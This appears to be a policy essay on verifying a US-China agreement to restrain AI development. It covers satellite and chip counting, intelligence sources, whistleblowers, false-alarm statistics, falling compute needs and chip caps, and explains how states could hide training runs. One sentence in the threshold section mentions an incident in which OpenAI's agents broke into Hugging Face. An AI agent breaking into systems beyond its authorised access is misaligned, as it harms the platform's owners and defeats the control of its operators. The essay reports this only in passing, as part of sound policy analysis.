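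Memory may be a better thing to count for now. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked beside the processor and feeds it data. Outside China, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. Epoch AI found that HBM limits Huawei's output more than processors do, so the memory supply gives a rough upper limit on how many complete chips Huawei can make. In 2026 Nvidia had 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei. Epoch AI expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese factories make more HBM. That extra production would raise the limit and make it harder for foreigners to estimate.

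If the United States only wants to keep its overall lead, it may be able to tolerate much of this uncertainty. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expected Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of HBM in 2028, its output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's, according to Epoch AI. The uncertainty is harder to accept under a compute threshold, because one forbidden run takes only a small part of a country's chips.

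China's own chips use more than twice as much power as Nvidia's for the same work, so a secret site using them would need more cooling and a bigger grid connection. That would make the site a little easier to spot in satellite images, just as trade records are becoming less useful. The cost of the extra electricity is unlikely to deter a cheater, since prices in some Chinese regions had fallen to $56 per megawatt-hour by 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*.

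### Data centres compared with silos

AI data centers most resemble missile silos while they are being built. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives construction times from just over a year to about 3.6 years. The project at Abilene, Texas, needed a few thousand workers and around two years, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. At Horinger, the first building was running 20 months after land clearing began. Satellites that pass every few days have many chances to photograph work on that scale.

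The last stage, filling a finished building with servers, is much quicker. Epoch AI allows about three months for it at Horinger, and the work happens indoors. A country could openly build data centres for ordinary business, leave some partly empty and install AI chips later. The extra cooling might reveal the new chips, unless the builders had installed it from the start.

Counting data centres also reveals less than counting silos did, because a data centre may hold no AI chips or tens of thousands. And it is harder to be sure that the count is complete. American analysts could rule out new Soviet missile complexes by 1968, but nobody can yet use public sources to rule out unknown Chinese data centres, though the US government may know more than it publishes.

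China can monitor American AI computing more easily than the United States can monitor China's. American companies file permits with local authorities for generators, water and construction, and many of these documents are online, where Chinese analysts can read the same ones Epoch AI uses. Under an agreement without inspectors, the United States would therefore learn less from public sources than China would, and would have to rely more on secret ones to make up the difference.

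A data centre can also become much more powerful without changing much on the outside, as Soviet silos did when they received the SS-19. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects that the site's computing capacity will grow about 4.5 times by 2028, while its power grows by only two-thirds. A limit in megawatts would be the easiest kind to check from outside, but the parties would have to lower it every year or two to hold computing capacity at the same level.

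## What spies, intercepts and whistleblowers add

Satellite pictures show that Huawei's campus at Horinger is running and roughly how much computing it can do, but not whether its chips are serving customers or training a new model, who works there, or who ordered the equipment and why. The staff know most of this, and their messages, contracts and invoices record much of it.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways of checking compliance. Three use equipment in or beside the chips. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. These could begin soonest because they need little new technology, but Baker and colleagues consider their reliability unclear. IFP expects that if Washington and Beijing made a deal before verification equipment was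 ready, intelligence agencies would probably play a large part in certifying compliance.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give these sources a formal role in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft treaty, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban large training runs and some AI research. It borrows the ABM Treaty's clauses on national technical means (NTM) and adds interviews, whistleblower protection and inspections of suspected sites, because Scher and colleagues don't think NTM could detect every dangerous violation.

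### Human sources

A human source is an insider who secretly informs a foreign government. Baker and colleagues list many kinds of insider who would know about an undeclared data centre: the researchers, the officials who ordered it, the builders, the maintenance and security staff, the suppliers of chips and electricity, and the people who handled contracts and payments. If a government instead hid a forbidden training run inside a declared data centre, far fewer people would need to know. The builders and suppliers might know of nothing unusual. Human sources therefore have more chances to expose hidden data centres, which satellites can also look for, than hidden work in declared ones.

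Hiding a building can also require telling more people about it. For example, only a few companies know how to put a data centre underwater, so a government that hired one of them would risk an informant there. Strider, a private intelligence company, and a Washington think tank found that China's first underwater AI computing centre, off Hainan, was supporting assistants based on DeepSeek's models, according to The Washington Times (2025). The centre was not secret, so this was easier than investigating a hidden one would be.

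Published credits give a rough idea of how many people a frontier model involves: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. Suppose each of 287 people has a 1% chance per year of informing a foreign government, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so within a year is

1 − 0.99²⁸⁷ ≈ 94%.

With 30 people it is only about 26%. Baker and colleagues warn that AI may take over much of the engineering, which would shrink the group. Managers and maintenance staff would probably remain, but a government could choose them carefully and watch them closely.

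The 1% figure is invented, and the Soviet biological weapons programme suggests it could be far too high. Its staff worked at least 300,000 person-years before one decisive informant, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected. At that rate, a project with 287 people would run for about a thousand years before such an informant came forward. A large staff therefore does not guarantee a leak, although AI researchers may be more likely to talk than Soviet scientists, who could not easily leave the country and many of whom knew only their own part of the work.

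### Intercepts and money

An intercepted message could contain the order to start a secret training run, or instructions for hiding it. IFP wants American agencies to target Chinese regulators, laboratory executives and research leads, the laboratories' computer systems, and the companies that supply their IT services and chips. It also wants a single organisation to recruit informants, intercept messages and hunt for foreign spies, and to give analysts access to the raw intelligence.

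An intelligence agency that breaks into a laboratory's network to confirm the size of a training run may also be able to copy the training code or the finished model. The laboratory can't tell whether an intruder wants to check the run or steal from it, so it will try to keep every intruder out. A careful cheater would keep secret work off connected networks, give orders in person, and perhaps send false messages on channels it knew others were monitoring.

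Financial records can reveal activity that requires no new construction. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) recommends looking for payments for rented chips and for signs of hiring. Baker and colleagues suggest checking whether an organisation's cash flows add up and whether its stated activities make sense. For example, a big AI company that claimed to use $1 billion of computing for weather simulations would warrant questions. Accounts are easy to forge, but anyone who helps forge them becomes a potential informant.

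Sales records can trace most chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite figures from Epoch AI that attribute 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to particular companies. They think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even 100,000 would be enough for three simultaneous 90-day training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP each.

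A public accusation in July 2026 included several details that satellites could not have supplied. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, said the Chinese company Moonshot AI had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which American rules bar from sale to Chinese companies. He said it had also used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Nvidia's head disagreed (Stan, 2026, *White House*). Kratsios also accused Moonshot of training its Kimi K3 model on an Anthropic model's outputs (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*).

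Satellite pictures of China would not have helped with the chips in Thailand or with training on another company's outputs. But Kratsios was least certain about what those chips were for, and a limit on training would depend on that fact.

### Interviews and whistleblowers

Under the draft treaty, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics or were working in neighbouring fields, and could track where they worked. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom a few hundred are critical to frontier development. If 50 of those critical researchers left for jobs they couldn't describe, somebody might notice. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed that the Americans were working on an atomic bomb because their physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission.

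Interviews can expose a violation even if nobody intends to reveal it, because people who lie together have to keep their stories consistent. Baker and colleagues note that better lie detectors would help, but they don't recommend developing them because governments could abuse them. The draft treaty lets a researcher's own government oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. That would protect the researcher from foreign pressure, but few people would disclose a state secret with an official from their own government present.

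Whistleblowers need a safe way to come forward. Baker and colleagues suggest that the host government regularly send relevant employees to a nearby building that the foreign monitors control. There, employees could check their employer's declarations against what they knew. Every visit would last the same time, so a long conversation wouldn't give anyone away. The two governments would agree in advance on what employees could disclose, to keep the programme from being used to steal trade secrets. Rewards could help too, if monitors paid only for allegations they had confirmed. The US financial regulator already pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their information.

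The draft treaty would ban retaliation against whistleblowers, cancel confidentiality agreements that prevent reporting, and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. The asylum offer has precedents in American law. A 1949 law let in up to 100 defectors a year with their families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union and the Baltic states.

The draft also has a serious flaw. It requires the treaty's technical body to protect whistleblowers' identities, but also to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments. A Chinese engineer's report of a Chinese violation would therefore reach the Chinese government. Even without a name, the contents might identify the engineer if only a few people knew about the project. The ban on retaliation would offer little protection, since the government responsible for enforcing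 it would be the one violating the treaty.

Researchers disagree about how much these sources would add. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblower programmes as very useful for checking on another country's chip clusters, even those as small as 16 H100s, which is far below what satellites can find. They expect countries to sign a treaty restricting AI only if many people are worried about it, and worried people are more likely to report a violation. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that smaller sites employ fewer people and leave fewer documents, so human evidence becomes scarcer along with the physical signs. They conclude that nobody could rule out a deliberately hidden site with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

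Scher and colleagues concede that secret efforts to develop superintelligence may be difficult to detect, for example inside military facilities. They think a determined intelligence service would probably notice a large project but might miss one with a few researchers and ordinary hardware. The risk of missing small projects matters most for their ban on research, which someone could break with very little equipment.

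### How sources combine

Several weak sources can be fairly strong together. Suppose an informant, an intercept programme and a financial investigation each have a 40% chance of detecting a particular violation. All three miss it with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, so the chance that at least one detects it is

1 − 0.6³ ≈ 78%.

This assumes that the sources are independent. If all three depend on the same leak, their combined chance of detecting cheating is still 40%. A shared cover story has a similar effect, as when vaccine production gave cover to the Soviet biological weapons programme. Suppose the cover story fools all three sources half the time and otherwise fails. If each source still has a 40% chance overall, it must detect the cheating 80% of the time when the story fails. The combined chance is then 0.5 × (1 − 0.2³), or about 50%.

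Sources can also seem independent when they aren't. In 2003 the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, told the United Nations that four sources had described Iraq's mobile biological weapons laboratories. American intelligence had relied almost entirely on one of them, a defector codenamed Curveball, and his story was false. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites a 2004 British inquiry as precedent for using informants and intercepts to find secret weapons programmes, but that inquiry also examined why British intelligence about Iraq's weapons had been wrong.

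It is therefore better to combine sources that would fail for different reasons. A satellite picture and an informant make a better pair than two informants from the same office. Baker and colleagues add that human sources can protect technical checks, because tampering with monitoring equipment takes accomplices who might talk.

### Why most alarms could be false

Suppose there is a 5% chance in any year that the other side is cheating, and that American intelligence raises an alarm in 80% of the years with cheating and 10% of the years without it. In 1,000 such years, 50 involve cheating, and 40 of those produce an alarm. The other 950 produce 95 false alarms. Only 40 of the 135 alarms, about 30%, are correct.

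The result depends heavily on the initial estimate of 5%. An official who initially put the chance of cheating at 50% would be 89% sure after the same alarm. Two officials could reason correctly from the same evidence and still reach very different conclusions, which helps explain why some of the Senate's disputes lasted so long.

More sources also mean more false alarms. In the example of three independent sources, each has a 40% chance of detecting cheating and a 10% chance of a false alarm, and the starting estimate is still 5%. The government must decide how many sources have to agree before it believes them.

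| Sources that must agree | Chance of catching a cheater | Chance of accusing an honest state | Chance that an accusation is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 78% | 27% | 13% |
| Any two | 35% | 3% | 40% |
| All three | 6% | 0.1% | 77% |

None of these rules catches most cheating while avoiding most false accusations. The 78% figure for combined sources looks much less impressive if nearly seven in eight accusations would be wrong.

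A government can partly avoid this dilemma by treating the first alarm as a reason to gather more evidence. In the earlier example, a second independent alarm of the same quality would raise the estimate from 30% to 77%. Baker and colleagues suggest first requesting clarification, then investigating the particular organisation or site, then asking for more intrusive access. In an emergency, the accuser could demand that the other side switch off some of its data centres during the investigation.

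Under the draft treaty, an accused government would have 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain. If that didn't resolve the concern, the accuser could request an inspection of the suspected site, with access within 24 hours of approval. But approval requires the consensus of a council whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. Blocking it would look suspicious, as Iraq's obstruction of inspectors did in the 1990s, but it wouldn't prove a violation.

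### Can each side see into the other equally well?

Monitoring is probably easier for China. It can read permits and local documents online, as anyone can, and follow American AI workers who argue about their employers in public, as more than 1,300 did in the letter of July 2026. American data centres also depend on Chinese-made components. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by the consultancy Gladstone AI, warns that this leaves them highly exposed to espionage and sabotage. No American government would regard such access as harmless monitoring. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes one attack from the report that could cost as little as $20,000 and disable a $2 billion data centre for at least six months.

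The United States has powerful satellites and intercept systems, but recruiting informants in China is dangerous. According to press reports, China broke up much of the CIA's network there between 2010 and 2012 and killed or imprisoned many of the informants. Chinese AI companies publish a good deal, including long lists of the researchers behind their models, but publications don't show what a company or an army is keeping back. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Michael Kuiken, a member of a congressional commission on China, told an audience that year he assumed China's best AI was "behind the curtain". People who assume this will be little reassured if an intelligence service finds nothing.

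Better security could make a deal harder to check. IFP recommends that American agencies help AI companies divide up sensitive information and detect and mislead spies. This makes sense as protection against theft, but it would also leave China with less evidence that the United States was complying. The clauses borrowed from the ABM Treaty wouldn't prevent this, because they protect national technical means and not human sources. A country could jail informants without violating those clauses.

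### Evidence that a government cannot show

A government may be sure of a violation but unable to prove it to anyone else without exposing its source. During the Cold War, the National Reconnaissance Office opposed a protest that would have revealed what one of its satellites had collected. Exposing a human source may get that person killed. If only 20 people know when a secret training run began, an accusation that mentions the date narrows the cheater's search to those 20. Revealing an intercept is less dangerous, but the other side will probably change its codes or stop using that line.

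A government that cannot reveal secret intelligence can sometimes use it to find evidence that it can show. Analysts might use an informant's tip to decide where to point a satellite, or which site to name in a request for inspection. Governments can also share intelligence privately, on condition that the recipient does not pass it on. The International Atomic Energy Agency has received satellite pictures and documents from its member states in this way, and it has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies rather than discovering them itself.

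Public accusations also strain diplomatic relations. Yu (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*, described rising tension after the accusations against Moonshot. The damage was evidently limited, since Trump and Xi still agreed to an AI dialogue in September.

Countries without strong intelligence services would have to take much of this on trust. Baker and colleagues suggest that a third country could rely on the United States and China to watch each other, because each has good reason to catch the other. That could work if either rival wanted to expose a violation, but not if both preferred to overlook each other's cheating. A third country would also struggle to tell a sound accusation from a self-serving one. An international agency could help compare the evidence, but few governments would authorise it to spy on them, so it would depend on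 whatever the stronger services chose to share.

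## What a compute footprint does not reveal

Satellites, chip counts and informants can help to find a large amount of computing power. But finding it protects a restraint deal only if dangerous AI needs that much and forbidden work looks different from permitted work. The first condition becomes less true every year, and the second rarely holds for chips in a closed building. These are the strongest technical objections to premises 2 and 3.

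### The same capability from less computing

Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) attributes the figure to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who published data on the company's training in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026). The figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, and many of the models "used considerably less" (backslashN, *backslashN's Shortform*, LessWrong, 2026).

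AI companies usually keep their compute figures secret. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the computing behind Claude and that much of the recent progress had come from better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

A treaty that banned training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore have allowed most of the year's Claude models. backslashN called this really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Someone less pessimistic replied on the same page that "most" allows exceptions, and that the strongest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more. If they did, the ban would still have covered the models that mattered most, at least this year.

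The longer-term fall in the compute needed for a given capability is harder to explain away. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated how fast it is happening. They used the results of 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. To measure how much capability extra compute adds, they compared models within three families of Meta's Llama models, where the models differ in size but share the same training methods. They counted any improvement at the frontier that extra compute could not explain as the result of better methods.

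Their estimate takes the form

yearly reduction in compute = exp(Δ*b* ÷ *k*) = exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6,

where Δ*b* is the capability gained each year from better methods, and *k* is the capability gained when training compute grows by a factor of about 2.7. So a result that needs a certain amount of compute today would need about a sixth as much in a year.

The sixfold estimate is very uncertain. Taken separately, the three Llama families give yearly reductions of about 4, 5 and 20 times, and the full range is from 1 (no reduction) to 50. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the highest figure but had no strong reason to drop it. Earlier work estimated a reduction of about threefold.

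A run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs 32,000 H100s and 45 MW for 90 days. The table shows what it would take to get the same result two years later.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Training compute | H100s for 90 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,000 | 45 MW |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,600 | 5 MW |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 890 | 1.3 MW |
| 20 times | 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP | 80 | 0.1 MW |

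Scher and Thiergart thought a cluster drawing about 6 MW was too small to detect by its electricity use. If the example's power draw falls sixfold a year, it drops below that level in a little over 13 months. At the more cautious estimate of threefold a year, it takes about 22 months.

The shrinkage may be slower at small scales because some new methods help large training runs much more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a technique that improves efficiency 1.1 times at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times at 10²⁵. A state confined to a small hidden cluster would gain less from such a method than the average efficiency improvement suggests. Ho and colleagues lacked the data to test whether efficiency gains depend on scale in this way.

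Other evidence suggests that progress is speeding up. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model, before any reinforcement learning, predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. Loss falls with both more compute and better methods, so this doesn't show that efficiency is improving seven times faster. But the finding gives little reason to expect the trend to stop.

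Better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability, and how much this hurts a deal depends on the deal's aim. If the aim is to stop anyone from building a model that could help design a pathogen, a fixed compute threshold becomes useless once such a model can be trained well below it. If the aim is to preserve a balance between two rivals, the damage is smaller, because better methods improve the legal training runs too. A cheater with 890 chips in 2028 would have roughly a 2026 model, while a rival openly using 32,000 chips would have a much better one.

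This reassurance fails if only one side knows the better method, and a new method leaves no distinct compute footprint. METR had extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Before publication, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because publishing it could have helped other developers. A foreign government watching Anthropic by satellite would know far less than readers of the redacted report.

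### One building, many uses

From outside, a data centre looks much the same whether it is answering customers' questions, training a model or running experiments for the next one, and it may do all three in a day.

The SALT negotiators had a similar difficulty with anti-aircraft missiles, and partly solved it by banning a kind of flight test that intelligence agencies had some chance of observing. A training run has no equivalent of a flight test, because it happens entirely indoors.

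The scale of legal computing makes a prohibited training run harder to detect. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million H100-hours, which would cost roughly $100 million to $210 million at the $1.50 to $3 an hour used in Denain and Wu's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026). Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, so one such run would be 1% or 2% of that quarter's spending. Anyone looking at the company's total power use would struggle to tell the run from an ordinary change in customer demand.

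It can also be hard to tell who is using a data centre. According to Epoch AI, SpaceX rents data centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, so knowing who owns a site doesn't identify its user. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how the group estimates the computing used by five of the largest developers. Each estimate combines computing for research with computing for inference. If specialists with public records can't reliably separate the two for these companies, an intelligence agency would have trouble doing so for a secretive one.

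Much of reinforcement learning is inference, which makes training even harder to distinguish from running a model for customers. In their main calculation, Denain and Wu assume that chips achieve 15–35% of their peak speed in pretraining but only 5–20% in reinforcement learning. So even somebody who could measure how much of their peak speed the chips reached might mistake reinforcement learning for serving customers.

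Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the world can't currently see what happens inside AI companies, and proposes to report how Anthropic divides its compute. That would help, but the figures would come from inside the company, as in any audit of compute use.

A state relying on NTM could therefore check a limit on the size or number of data centres, but it could not verify a promise to use chips only for inference or to keep AI systems out of AI research.

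### Capability added outside the large run

Compute thresholds date from a period when pretraining took 90–99% of a model's training compute, according to a joint piece by Epoch AI and a Google DeepMind policy newsletter. Bigger pretraining runs reliably produced better models then, but reinforcement learning has weakened that connection.

OpenAI's o1 was probably GPT-4o with further training in step-by-step reasoning and more computing time for each answer. Epoch AI guesses that this training took less than a tenth of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o. o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. Epoch AI thinks that spending the same compute on more pretraining would have made almost no difference. DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved from 10% to 71% on a mathematics competition during reinforcement learning that used about a fifth as much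 compute as its pretraining.

Pretraining loss can roughly separate the two sources of capability, because it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and a later OpenAI model, o3, had about the same loss. But their capability scores were 127 and 149, and reinforcement learning accounted for much of the difference (Lorica, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026). oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports a similar pattern for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 130, 133 and 140 with nearly equal loss. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, meaning better pretraining, but scored only 137.

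These gains were large enough to show up across the industry. The best score on Epoch AI's capability index grew almost twice as fast in the two years from April 2024 as in the two years before, and the acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models.

A threshold on *all* training compute would in principle cover reinforcement learning, whose share has grown quickly and is no longer negligible. But an outside observer could still miss capability that a developer adds to a finished model in later rounds of training, because no single round needs to be large. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for further training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. This is a guess, but it describes a violation with very large effects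 and a modest compute footprint, which is exactly the case the five premises can't handle.

AI systems can become more capable after training ends. The UK's AI Security Institute tested AI agents with different limits on how much computing they could use on a task. The institute's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limits changed how capable the agents appeared, how hard a task they could solve and how fast frontier AI seemed to be advancing. Tools such as web search and coding software also help. If two governments owned identical models, the one with more chips to run them could get much more out of its copy.

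Distillation is another source of capability that the usual compute totals miss. A developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a stronger "teacher". An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and took 3% of the compute. Epoch AI says current rules typically count only the student's training, although the teacher's training determined most of what the student could learn. The teacher may belong to a rival. Anthropic says the Chinese company MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude. A deal that measured only each country's own training runs would miss capability that one country had copied from the other.

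### Several sites and many copies

A developer can also divide a training run between data centres. This is harder than using one site because the chips must exchange results over longer distances, but researchers have developed methods that need less communication. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, warns that progress in distributed training could significantly challenge rules against training above a certain scale. Dividing a run takes about the same number of chips, or slightly more, but no single site has to be large, so it hampers satellite searches for large sites more than it hampers chip accounting.

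A trained model is a file, so deleting it leaves nothing for satellites to photograph, and outsiders cannot confirm that it was the only copy. By contrast, a government that agreed to give up a missile launcher under SALT I had to dismantle it by agreed procedures, and the other side's satellites could photograph the result. A state might keep a forbidden model on a few disks for years. Outsiders could see signs of it only if the state ran it on a large scale, and those signs would look like ordinary inference.

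Copying also limits how long a deal between two countries could keep a capability rare. In October 2026, the best model whose weights anyone could download was six to seven months behind closed models in cyber abilities, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Because Chinese and American companies make most of these downloadable models, Washington and Beijing could perhaps stop new ones from appearing, but they couldn't recall those already published.

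### Research takes more compute than the final run

The first reply to these objections is that the final training run is a small part of the work. Before it, a developer tests ideas at various sizes, generates training data and trains models that outsiders never see. Denain and Wu estimated that the final runs of released models took 9.6% of the research computing budget at OpenAI in 2024, and 22.6% and 12.3% at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. These are shares of spending, not FLOP, but spending is arguably the better guide to a footprint because idle or inefficient chips still need to be housed.

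Suppose a developer completes one 90-day run at 45 MW each year, which averages about 11 MW over the year. If the run accounts for 9.6% of the developer's research computing, as at OpenAI, the total averages about 115 MW. At MiniMax's share, it averages 49 MW. Either total is much easier to find than a run that has shrunk to 1.3 MW.

The reply restores a factor of about four to ten, which efficiency gains of sixfold a year would cancel in 10 to 16 months. It also helps less against a state that only wants to catch up, because such a state can learn which ideas are worth trying from publications, rumours and a rival's models, and skip many of the failed experiments. MiniMax's higher share fits this explanation, but Z.ai's doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle it.

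Some valuable research needs hardly any computing. Barnett examined 36 improvements to pretraining that Meta and DeepSeek used in leading open models. About half would have been possible with only eight H100s. His figures omit failed experiments and the larger tests that often follow a first paper, so they understate the computing required. Requirements are also growing, and if the trend continues to 2028, the median new method will take about 1,000 H100s to develop. That would seriously constrain a university but not a government, and a cluster of that size draws only about 1.4 MW.

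A shortage of chips would still slow a secret project. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

progress in methods ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

If research progress scales with compute to the power of 0.45, a secret laboratory with as many researchers as its rival and a tenth of the chips would progress about 35% as fast (0.1^0.45 ≈ 0.35). That exponent is one modeller's choice, and the labour in the formula can be human or AI. If AI systems do most of the research, they need chips too, which makes the secret laboratory's shortage worse. A small hidden project is therefore unlikely to overtake a large open one that keeps working, though it might overtake a rival that has stopped.

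### Lowering the threshold

If dangerous models need less compute each year, governments can lower the threshold. Anthropic called 10²⁶ FLOP a starting point when it supported SB 53, a Californian AI law. Since June 2026 it has proposed 10²⁵ for regulating large developers. According to IT之家, McCandlish thinks the lower threshold would affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believes it trains more efficiently. He also said the rules didn't cover the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because they relied on the 10²⁶ threshold alone.

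If efficiency improves sixfold a year, lowering the threshold tenfold makes up for about 15 months of gains. If it improves threefold a year, the same cut makes up for about 25 months. The parties would then have to lower the threshold again, and a treaty that needs renegotiating every year or two gives opponents many chances to end it. The parties could agree on a schedule of reductions in advance, but estimates of the yearly improvement range from a factor of 1 to a factor of 50, which is a poor basis for a schedule.

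Lower thresholds also catch more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concluded from a similar forecast that governments must either cope with very many models or *raise* their thresholds over time. In October, the investor David Sacks made a related political objection to Anthropic's draft of an American AI safety bill, saying it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

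A domestic law can use a low threshold because it doesn't have to ban the models that cross it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using thresholds only as a first filter, to pick out models for closer examination. Anthropic's bill seems to work this way. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of very serious harm, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). The government can also require companies to report their training compute and punish them for lying.

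Lowering the compute threshold makes the rule fit the danger better, but it also makes violations harder for a foreign intelligence service to detect. A 90-day run of 10²⁵ FLOP on H100s draws about 4.5 MW, already below the 6 MW level. A lower threshold therefore does almost nothing to restore an agreement that relies on national technical means (NTM) alone. Enforcing the lower threshold would require access to developers' records, and even then it would miss some of the capability gained through distillation or longer reasoning, which is why Epoch AI expects simple updates to be insufficient. A limit on pretraining loss would track improvements in methods more directly, but it also ignores reinforcement learning and depends on access to those records.

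### Limiting chips instead of runs

The last option is to limit the total number of chips in each country instead of trying to identify individual runs. Barnett distinguishes caps on operations, which limit how much computing someone does, from caps on hardware, which limit how fast they can do it. A hardware cap applies equally to pretraining, reinforcement learning, research and long reasoning. Developers can't evade it by splitting a run between sites, because every chip counts wherever it is.

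This largely answers the objection that uses can't be told apart, because the use no longer matters. It also fits the evidence that outsiders can collect, such as factory output, memory supplies and data centre construction. Koopmanschap and Barten thought nobody could rule out a hidden site with as many as 100,000 H100s, but even that site would hold well under 1% of the world's frontier chips. A cheater on that scale would gain little in a contest that depended on total computing power.

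A chip limit does much less to hold back capabilities. Ho and colleagues found that the frontier had advanced by about 0.55 units a year on their scale. They estimated that better methods alone would add about 0.3 units a year (range 0.1 to 0.5) if training compute stayed fixed. Freezing compute would therefore cut the pace by a little under half on their central estimates. The cut might be larger in practice, because a freeze would also deprive researchers of computing for new experiments, but it would still fall well short of a halt.

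Even if hidden chips were a small share of the total, they could still be dangerous if one model of a certain capability were enough to do great harm or give its owner a lasting lead. If the compute needed for a given result falls to a sixth each year, 100,000 hidden H100s could in two years produce results that would take 3.6 million today.

Limiting compute would hurt many people besides the leading laboratories. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, so a freeze would quickly leave customers with far less than they expect. Epoch AI also estimates that the best-funded frontier developers together probably still use less than half of the world's AI compute. If a limit applied only to those companies, the larger part would remain unrestricted, and a government could redirect some of it to training. Extending the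 limit to everyone would close that gap, but hospitals, banks and software firms would then compete with the laboratories for the same chips.

A cap near today's level would also leave both countries with enormous stocks of chips, mostly serving customers. Larsen and colleagues warn that companies that move their computing away from capabilities research can later move it back, and that methods discovered but not used in the meantime would make the resulting jump in capabilities bigger. The chips would be legal and the other side would know roughly how many there were, but it would not see them switch back to research.

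## Whether detection would come in time and deter cheating

If a government discovers that its rival has switched some legal chips back to forbidden research, the discovery is useful only if it comes early enough for a response (premise 4). The deal is much safer if fear of that response stops the rival from trying (premise 5). Whether there is time to respond and whether the rival is deterred both depend on what it stands to gain by cheating.

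### When cheating stops paying

Let *G* be how much a government gains by cheating unnoticed, and *L* how much it loses if the other side catches it and responds, both compared with keeping the deal. If *p* is the chance that the other side catches it, cheating brings an average of

(1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*.

This is negative, so cheating doesn't pay, when

*p* > *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*).

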